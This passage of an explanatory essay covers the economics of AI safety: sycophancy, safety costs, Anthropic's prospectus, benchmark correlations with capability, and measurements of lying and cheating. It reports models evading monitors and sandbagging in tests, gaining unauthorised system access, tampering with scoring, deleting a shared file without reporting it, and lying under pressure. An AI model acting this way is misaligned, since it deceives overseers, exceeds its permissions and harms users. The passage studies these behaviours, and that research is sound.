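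*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar preference in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged their views. They thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. A company that removed this sycophancy might therefore get complaints that it had introduced bias.

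A smaller study suggests the opposite. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), 100 participants used either the standard version of ChatGPT or one designed to be sycophantic, and could check its answers. Those who used the sycophantic version trusted it less. The results may differ because people can look up a fact but can't easily find out who was right in a quarrel. If so, users favor flattery unless they can see that it has misled them.

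Whether customers will pay for honesty probably depends on who they are. A company that uses a model to check its accounts wants to hear about errors, whereas someone who chats with a model in the evening may choose the most agreeable one. These studies measured what people liked after short conversations, not what they bought over months, so they do not show how much money a company would lose by making its model honest. But they do refute the claim that alignment always makes a product more attractive.

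### What safety costs to provide

Safety training can also reduce a model's performance. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, to refuse harmful requests. They then tested it on mathematics and science. Training on short, direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by about 31%. Training on examples that included reasoning lowered accuracy by only about 7%, but the model still complied with many harmful requests.

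*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) suggests that a different training method can avoid most of this loss. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left the reasoning model's original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. They report that the model became about as safe as one retrained in full, with little or no loss of reasoning ability. So the large loss in the first study came at least partly from the training method. A company in a hurry might still accept that loss or skip the safety training.

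Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs have different drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one such system. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to obtain dangerous information, mostly about chemical and biological weapons, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would refuse about 38,000 more of them.

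Within a year Anthropic had made the protection much more efficient. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) runs lightweight checks on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. It adds about 1% to the computation required and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The protection is still a small commercial drawback, since hardly anyone buys a chatbot because it refuses to help strangers build weapons, while a chemistry teacher whose harmless question it refuses may well go elsewhere.

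OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles dangerous requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones, so at least here the company did not have to trade one for the other. But OpenAI also began to monitor the model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. It describes the computing cost as significant but gives no figure.

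The same document reports a problem that customers would be unlikely to notice. GPT-6 Astra has more control than its predecessor over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found the model less likely overall to break safety rules, and saw the evasion mostly when testers had asked for it. But the company had become less able to catch a misaligned model, even as the behaviour that customers see improved. OpenAI advertised the improvement to businesses and did not mention the decline on its sales page.

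### What Anthropic tells its investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors what might reduce the shares' value. Anthropic has long presented itself as safety-minded, so its prospectus is a useful record of how safety can help or hurt a business.

Anthropic treats safety partly as a commercial asset. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company courts business customers by emphasising its attention to safety. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that safety incidents could damage its reputation and business. Four of its models have already gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access,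 then changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Investors have a financial reason to want fewer such incidents, even if they are not concerned about AI's risks to humanity.

But Anthropic can also lose customers over safety. The company would not agree to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1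 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

This dispute was about the terms on which Anthropic sells its models, not how it trains them. It is still relevant because developers also train models to refuse uses they object to. Whether such a model counts as aligned depends on whose intentions matter, since it does what its developer intends but a customer who wanted the forbidden use considers the refusal a defect.

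Anthropic's legal form might also lower its share price. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this duty could lead some investors to value the stock less. A company that planned to pay for safety only when safety was profitable would not need such a duty.

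The prospectus also describes commercial pressure that works against safety. Mills notes that Anthropic's success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than the company can develop and test safety measures. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the company won't slow its frontier AI work on its own, because it says doing so would be useless unless the whole industry took part. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors and avoid lawsuits, so this one may not reveal how Anthropic would behave in a crisis. But it suggests that Anthropic does not expect investors to welcome large sacrifices for safety.

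Two of the warnings show why even a company that plans carefully for its own future might spend too little on preventing a catastrophe. The first is that a serious accident with any leading AI system could damage the whole industry, including Anthropic. A company that prevents such an accident protects its competitors for free, and their carelessness can still hurt it however much it spends. The second is that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Uninsurable losses that exceed the company's assets would fall on other people.

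Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for them. Securities law requires companies to warn investors, but neither that law nor ordinary market pressure makes companies account for harm to other people.

### Which failures buyers will pay to fix

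Buyers have the most reason to pay for a fix when they can see the failure and it harms them. They have much less reason when the failure is hidden, rare or in the future, or when it mainly harms someone else. The verdicts below are estimates based on these cases, since nobody has measured what buyers would pay for each fix.

| Failure | Do buyers notice it? | Who is harmed? | Likely demand for a fix |
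|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes data or reveals secrets | Usually | The buyer | Strong |
| An agent overstates its work | Only if they check | The buyer | Moderate, and stronger where checking is easy |
| A chatbot flatters its user | Often not | The user and people around them | Weak, and sometimes negative |
| A model helps someone build a weapon | Rarely | Mostly strangers | Weak, apart from concern about reputation |
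| A model can evade its developer's monitors | No | Possibly everyone | Weak |
| A future system seeks power | Not yet | Possibly everyone | Very weak |

The middle rows can change. Better tools for checking an agent's work would expose more of its false reports and increase the demand for honesty. Laws that make developers pay for harm to strangers can increase the demand for preventing it. The last two rows are harder to change, because the clearest evidence of the failure might be a disaster.

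*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives three reasons why companies are likely to neglect large-scale risks. Competition encourages them to spend on whatever gives them an advantage over rivals. Usefulness is also easier to see than safety, because users quickly report whether a model helped them, whereas a rare failure may not appear in any test before release. Finally, companies keep much of the profit from AI but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Guest and colleagues did not try to measure that share, so their argument cannot be used to estimate how much companies will neglect these risks.

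Companies spend money on risks their customers can't see. OpenAI monitors its models at significant cost, and Anthropic pays to run filters against weapons research. They may do so because of their values or those of their staff, or because they fear regulation, lawsuits and public anger. These motives reduce the shortfall in spending, but they are less dependable than the prospect of a sale. If a competitor can charge less for the same service by spending nothing on these risks, customers have little reason not to switch.

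### How a partial fix can make things worse

Because private and public costs differ, an alignment method may make a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley".

Suppose a new system would earn its developer $10 billion and bring society $30 billion in benefits, including those profits. An accident would cost the developer $100 billion, which is everything it has, and society $3 trillion. On average, the developer gains from releasing the system if the chance of an accident is below 10%, but society gains only if that chance is below 1%.

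| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$10 billion | −$570 billion | No |
| 5% | $5 billion | −$120 billion | Yes |
| 0.5% | $9.5 billion | $15 billion | Yes |

A method that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% leaves society $120 billion worse off on average, because the developer releases a system it would otherwise have kept off the market. A further cut to 0.5% makes the release worthwhile for everyone. The problem resembles the risk compensation in the earlier models, but it only requires the developer to ignore the costs that fall on other people, not to build a more powerful system or race against a rival.

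Guest and colleagues recommend rules that bring the developer's decision closer to society's interests, rather than an end to alignment work. One such rule is a licence that a regulator can refuse when a release is too risky. In this example, a regulator with a limit of 1% would block the release at 5%, which would give the developer a financial reason to pay for the remaining improvement even though customers do not demand it.

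### What public and charitable funders should pay for

Guest and colleagues wrote mainly for governments, international organisations and charitable foundations. They advise these funders to favour alignment work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it increases AI's usefulness. Their main reason is that companies already want to pay for usefulness. A funder that supports work to increase it may only replace money a company would have spent, freeing the company to spend that money on something else. They expect usefulness will often benefit society and do not regard it as bad in itself.

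Suppose a funder is choosing between two projects. The first would reduce risk by ten units, but there is a 90% chance that a company would do equivalent work at the same time, so funding it adds only one unit on average. The second would reduce risk by four units, and the chance that a company would do it is 10%, so funding it adds 3.6 units on average. The funder should choose the second project, even though the first is more valuable as research.

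Guest and colleagues take most of their examples from Hendrycks's list of areas with little spillover and add research on deliberately misaligned test models. Some of their reviewers disagreed with the examples, and whether an example holds may depend on the details of the project.

The right choice also depends on how much money a funder has. The best projects on this measure can use only a limited amount. Once they have enough, further grants have to fund research that also makes AI more useful, and those grants may still be worthwhile. A large government programme would therefore support some commercially valuable research that a small foundation should not fund.

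People who look for alignment windfalls would have funders discover methods that companies will later adopt for profit. Funders can do this and still avoid work that companies already want, because companies don't know in advance which methods will be profitable, as the early doubts about RLHF showed. A funder could have supported RLHF early and withdrawn once companies took it up. Research that might eventually make money can still merit funding if no company would do it soon without help.

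Companies may ignore alignment research that has no commercial use. A reliable method for detecting a model that hides its aims would make nobody safer if developers did not run it. Funders who support such methods may also need to support outside auditors or licensing rules that would make companies use them. They can also help make the methods cheaper to run, as Anthropic did with its filters, so that companies need less persuasion.

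Funders also have to consider who will control the aligned system. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI trained it first to be as helpful as possible and only later to be harmless. Guest and colleagues cite a tester who posed as an anti-AI radical with the early version, which suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named some of them. That version was obedient, which is the part of alignment customers pay for most readily, and it would have been more useful to a malicious customer than the version OpenAI released.

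Guest and colleagues want to keep companies and researchers from relabelling ordinary product work as safety. They would have applicants explain in detail why a project reduces risk in particular, and have outside experts look for flaws in the explanation. They also want researchers to say whether a method is likely to keep working as AI becomes more capable. Otherwise, fixing the failures that customers see could give everyone false confidence about failures that customers do not see.

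## Whether safety measurements rise with general capability

Hendrycks's rule works only if researchers can measure safety separately from general capability. If every safety score rose whenever a model became smarter, a funder who asked for differential progress could not tell whether a project had delivered any. In 2024 Richard Ren, Hendrycks and ten colleagues tested how closely safety scores follow capability. They titled their paper *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

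### Ranking the same models twice

The researchers compared 26 chat models, including versions of Llama 3 and Mixtral that are now long out of date. Their method has three steps:

1. Record each model's score on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. This gives a table with 26 rows and 12 columns. Rescale every column to have an average of 0 and the same spread, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores vary more.
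2. Combine the 12 columns into one capability score with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that separates the models most widely. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks tends to do well on the others, so the sum mostly reflects what they have in common.
3. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two orders agree.

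The capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it equals 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of them have ranks that differ by one, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. The correlation ranges from −100% for opposite orders to 100% for identical orders. The researchers reversed some scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

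To judge what counts as a high correlation, the researchers compared the capability benchmarks with one another and found an average correlation of 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation ranks models much as another capability benchmark would. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
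|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Answers language questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Converses well, according to an AI judge | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
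| Calibration error | States confidence that matches its success rate | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated text designed to unlock harmful answers | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge that could help to build weapons | −87.5% |

The figure for calibration error compares it with accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and the others use the combined capability score.

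Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study mostly tracked general capability. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, which measure how much people would like a model's answers, correlated with capability about as strongly as the capability benchmarks did with each other. This fits Hendrycks's suspicion that training on preferences rewards smarter models.

The benchmarks with low or negative correlations mostly test how a model behaves, while those with high correlations mostly test what it knows. For instance, ETHICS asks a model to recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI records whether it does wrong in a game. The researchers offer this distinction tentatively because they found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to the results. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that the accompanying text answers and some that it does not. The correlation was −37.3% for the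 unanswerable questions and 76.8% for the answerable ones, which largely test reading comprehension. BBQ's creators included the answerable questions for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as evidence of safety.

A score with a strongly negative correlation to capability still depends on capability. The WMDP score depends on it almost as much as the QuALITY score does, but in the opposite direction, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. Training a larger model would lower such a score, so nobody can safetywash with it by doing so.

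With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. If the models were a random sample, a measured correlation of 20% would be compatible with a true value from about −20% to 55%, and one of 79% with a true value from about 57% to 90%. The real uncertainty is probably larger because several of the models came from the same families. The gap between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI is far too wide to be due to chance, but the differences among ETHICS, ANLI and TruthfulQA are too small to rank them.

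### Why a high correlation is not a spillover

These correlations show whether more capable models get better safety scores, whereas a capability spillover occurs when safety work makes models more capable. A method can improve a score that tracks capability without making the model more capable, just as shooting practice can help basketball players score more points without making them taller, even though taller players may score more.

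Safety scores can rise with capability across models even when a particular method improves safety alone. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 for capability and 30, 50 and 70 for safety. The rank correlation between the two is 100%. If a new method adds 15 points to each model's safety score and nothing to its capability, the correlation is still 100%, but all 15 points count as differential progress under the trend test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. InstructGPT is a real example. Across models, people tend to prefer the answers of more capable ones, yet RLHF made people prefer GPT-3's answers to those it gave before, while lowering several of its academic scores.

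The correlations could also have causes other than capability. Companies that can afford to train the largest models can usually afford more safety training too, which would make capable models look safer even if their capability contributed nothing.

This matters most for the researchers' conclusions about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Scores on two datasets used in that work, QuALITY and a graduate-level science test called GPQA (77.7%), correlated highly with general capability, and the researchers argued that many oversight methods are repackaged ways to improve capability. But a model's own score on hard science questions was bound to rise with capability. An oversight experiment can use the same questions to measure how much a method helps a non-expert judge a model's answers, which a ranking of models doesn't show.

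The researchers considered solving this by comparing methods on the same model, but argued that such norms rarely last. Early work on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures used scores that controlled for capability, and later work drifted to scores that did not. Once a score becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise it in the easiest way, often by training a larger model. This is a good reason to prefer benchmarks whose scores don't rise with capability, but a weaker reason to dismiss a method that someone has tested properly on one whose scores do.

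### Two measures of calibration

The study's two measures of calibration differ sharply in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. Across chat models, the correlation was only 20.1% for calibration error but 95.5% for the Brier score. The results for image classifiers were similar, at 15.2% and 98.5%.

The two weather forecasters in the earlier example were equally well calibrated, but the better-informed one had a much lower (better) Brier score. The score splits exactly into two parts:

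Brier score = average of (f − c)² + average of f(1 − f),

where c is the stated chance of rain and f is how often it rains on days with that forecast. The first part measures miscalibration, and its square root is the calibration error in the study. The second part, called refinement, shrinks as f approaches 0 or 1, which happens when the forecaster knows enough to separate wet days from dry ones. Adding an overconfident third forecaster shows how the parts can conflict.

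| Forecaster | Miscalibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, always says 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Informed, says 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Equally informed, says 100% or 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The overconfident forecaster is the only badly calibrated one, but gets a far better Brier score than the uninformed one. Language models differ greatly in what they know, so when researchers compare them by Brier score, differences in refinement far outweigh differences in calibration. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare calibration techniques on a single model whose knowledge stays the same.

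A low correlation across models can also hide what one stage of training does. In the same study, calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have had only pretraining. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, but much less well afterwards. The 20.1% figure would not show either effect because it compares chat models only with each other.

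### Honesty without accuracy

TruthfulQA tracked capability so closely partly because it tests whether a model's answers are correct. Some of the same team later designed a benchmark, MASK, to measure honesty alone, and tested 30 leading models on it (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*).

Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a statement with a known answer, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test first gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement that would read better with a lower figure. It then asks about the same fact three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no facts, it adds two indirect questions to check that the model's answers are consistent. Another AI model reads all the answers and identifies the position each one takes.

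Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, and they count the model as lying if it contradicts that belief under pressure. A wrong belief counts against the model's accuracy, not its honesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses MASK to test a way of making models more honest, lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and to stand by an earlier lie.

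Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Some of the remaining answers were evasive, and no leading model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models knew more but lied more often. This is much better evidence than TruthfulQA can give that honesty does not automatically improve with capability, although the scoring probably exaggerates the negative trend. A model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot contradict that belief, so its answer is not counted as a lie, and smaller models have fewer consistent beliefs. If a small model has beliefs about 40% of the facts and a large one about 90%, and each contradicts half of its beliefs, the small model lies in 20% of the examples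 and the large one in 45%, even though they are equally dishonest about what they know.

The automatic grading is also imperfect, matching human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked examples. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the grading 83.6% of the time.

MASK also tests two methods of making a given model more honest, which provides evidence that correlations cannot. Putting an instruction to be honest before the user's prompt improved the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and by 8.8% with 13 billion. The other method trained small additions to the network that push its internal activity towards the pattern it shows when told to be honest. This improved the score by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger one. An instruction doesn't change the model's parameters or knowledge, so at least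 some gains in honesty don't require a more capable model, though neither method came close to eliminating lies.

### Guessing and admitting ignorance

A model can also mislead people without contradicting its own beliefs, by guessing when it does not know the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

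| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The models gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it hardly ever declined to answer. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of one technique. It does show that a model's accuracy on a test is weak evidence of how often it will mislead its users.

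There is also a theoretical reason to expect that safety measurements and general capability won't always rise together. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A more intelligent model can't work out a birthday it never learned, but any model that can recognise its ignorance can decline to answer. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply say so when asked a question in Māori. A model that knows some Māori has the harder task of deciding how far to trust its answer.

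Most benchmarks discourage models from admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it doesn't know, because a guess might earn a point.

Capability scores that reward guessing distort comparisons with safety. Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions without guessing, and each question has four options. The model that leaves the other 30 blank scores 70, while the one that guesses at random scores 77.5 on average. Teaching the second model to abstain instead of guessing would appear to impose an alignment tax of 7.5 points, even though its knowledge would be unchanged.

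Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, no answer would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the results above would give gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. However, neither model was told about a penalty, and a good model would guess less if it were. The researchers want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule because a separate honesty test would have little influence on developers who compete on the other scores.

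### Cheating by agents

For agents, the most recent figures come from the public record that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its cheating test, which has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

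The rates below are averages over the 25 scenarios. Those for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
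| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but a single scenario could account for the whole difference. A model that cheated in every run of one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between either model and Grok 4.7 is much too large to come from one scenario.

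Across all 20 models that Gray Swan tested, cheating may still fall as capability rises. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the strongest public models, took the first seven places. Capable agents may have less need to cheat on ordinary tasks because they can do them properly, or these two companies may have put more effort into training cheating out of their models.

Other tests give mixed results. In *Chasing the Public Score*, stronger agents exploited the evaluation more often. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from AISI, the UK government's institute for testing AI, reports no clear trend. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits, and all five sometimes tried to break the rules. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, lists the rates, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Among OpenAI's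 models, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often and GPT-5.5 least often, with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in between. AISI concludes that training methods, including alignment training, strongly influence this behaviour. Five models are too few to rule out a moderate trend, but AISI's conclusion is consistent with the wide differences that Gray Swan found.

The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did so when they saw that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low rate for a single agent therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in a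 team, and the model that cheats less than another when alone could cheat more when deployed with other agents.

Finally, these measurements depend on detecting cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that most tests rely on people or AI judges, who can be unreliable. If more capable agents hide their cheating better, such tests will make them look more honest than they are, and the measured trend with capability will be wrong. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks and uses a program to detect whether an agent has exploited one. The program detects only the use of planted loopholes, and a very capable agent might find others.

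### Tests that a useless model could win

A safety benchmark can be independent of capability and still be worthless. Safety scores assigned at random, for example, would have almost no correlation with capability. More realistic benchmarks can fail in a similar way. A model that never answered a question would make no errors on SimpleQA, and one that refused every request would never help anyone build a weapon.

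Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index built to avoid this problem. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the first. A model that refuses everything loses points on the harmless requests.

A better test of this kind may be more correlated with capability. A model can refuse everything without understanding any of it, but it has to understand a chemistry question to judge whether a student or a would-be poisoner is more likely to need the answer. A more capable model may therefore get a better combined score without any new safety work. Researchers who insisted on a correlation near zero might end up with the cruder test.

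The index also shows how hard it is to tell whether a safety score reflects a model's training or the filters around it. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without any safety filters. This is a realistic test of what a determined user would face, but a closed model may score better because of its developer's filters rather than its training. In that case, a correlation between capability and the index would partly reflect which developers keep their strongest models closed.

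### Independent of capability but still worth money

Even if safety could be measured perfectly apart from capability, improving it could still make a model more commercially useful. A buyer choosing between two equally capable agents might prefer the one that cheats less often. On 1,000 tasks like those in Gray Swan's test, a firm could expect GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat about 8 times and Claude Fable 5.2 about 41 times, and its staff would have to find and repair the damage. Artificial Analysis publishes its safety index partly to help buyers choose a model.

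Commercial incentives can also discourage safety work. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable in 2024, and since many users like flattery, a developer that fixed it might lose customers even if general capability stayed the same. Funders can't use the sign or size of a benchmark's correlation with capability to predict whether companies will pay for the work.

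## How much alignment work speeds up AI development

The dispute over spillovers from alignment research depends heavily on how much sooner they bring powerful AI. Hardly anyone would give up a piece of research because it brought powerful AI closer by an afternoon, but there would be a serious case against research that brought it closer by a year. One of the most detailed public attempts to estimate the size of the effect is an argument between Christiano and Habryka in the comments on a 2023 blog post.

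### How a better-behaved model could speed up AI

The most obvious way alignment work speeds up AI development is by improving products, which then bring in more money. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for computing power, which "keeps the flywheel going".

Publicity from a product can speed up AI development even if the product earns little. An impressive chatbot shows rivals, investors and governments what AI can do, and they may start a race in which they spend far more than the chatbot ever earns. In that case, the company's decision to release and promote the chatbot matters at least as much as the research behind it.

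Alignment work can also lead to an earlier release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, so with better training the model would probably have gone on sale in October. An earlier release brings in revenue sooner, and anyone adding up the ways alignment work speeds up development has to avoid counting that revenue twice. It also exposes people sooner to any dangers the model poses, even if the next model arrives no earlier.

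AI companies also use their own models to write code and run experiments. An agent that stays on task and reports its failures wastes less of researchers' time, which speeds up their work even if no customer uses the agent. This effect was negligible in 2023 but is now large.

### Christiano's estimate for the whole field

In his exchange with Hendrycks, Christiano expected that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillovers into capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that adding 10% more capability researchers might speed up progress by only 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers should add less than that, because they are aiming at something else.

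Ten years is about 520 weeks, so a 1% speed-up brings the end of a ten-year period forward by about five weeks.

More recent models of AI research give figures close to Christiano's 3%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of computing power and better algorithms. In a simple version of this model, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. With 10% more labour, researchers would improve algorithms about 5% faster. Cotra's figures imply that better algorithms normally supply half to two-thirds of overall progress, so overall progress would be 2.4% to 3.3% faster.

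In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would double in pace if researchers worked about five times as fast. It disputes an Anthropic estimate implying that they would need to work closer to forty times as fast. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a 10% increase in speed would add about 4% to the pace of progress on Redwood Research's figure and just under 2% on Anthropic's. Hiring 10% more people would add less, since a larger team needs more coordination.

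The step from 3% to "less than 1%" has much weaker support. Christiano assumed that safety researchers speed up AI development by accident less than a third as much as capability researchers do on purpose. That seems reasonable on average, but he gave no measurement to support it. The table shows how the result changes with this assumption and others.

| Assumption | Speed-up | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
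| Christiano's upper limit, over ten years | 1% | 5 weeks |
| A fifth of researchers work on safety, not a tenth | About 2% | 10 weeks |
| Safety researchers add as much by accident as others do on purpose | 3% | 15 weeks |
| Each gain attracts money that buys half as much again, and so on | 2% | 10 weeks |
| Powerful AI is three years away, not ten | 1% | 11 days |

These changes multiply together, so if a fifth of researchers work on safety, contribute as much as anyone else and attract money in this way, the speed-up is about 12%, and powerful AI arrives more than a year early. Christiano's figure is a reasonable default, but several moderate errors in the same direction would make it badly wrong.

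An average can also hide a single very important idea. One participant in the exchange objected that safety researchers have had some of the most valuable ideas in AI, such as Christiano's own work on human feedback. Christiano replied that clever ideas from any group mostly make little difference, because AI researchers persistently overrate them and underrate spending more on larger models. He thought that any speedup from people concerned about safety came almost entirely from correcting that mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

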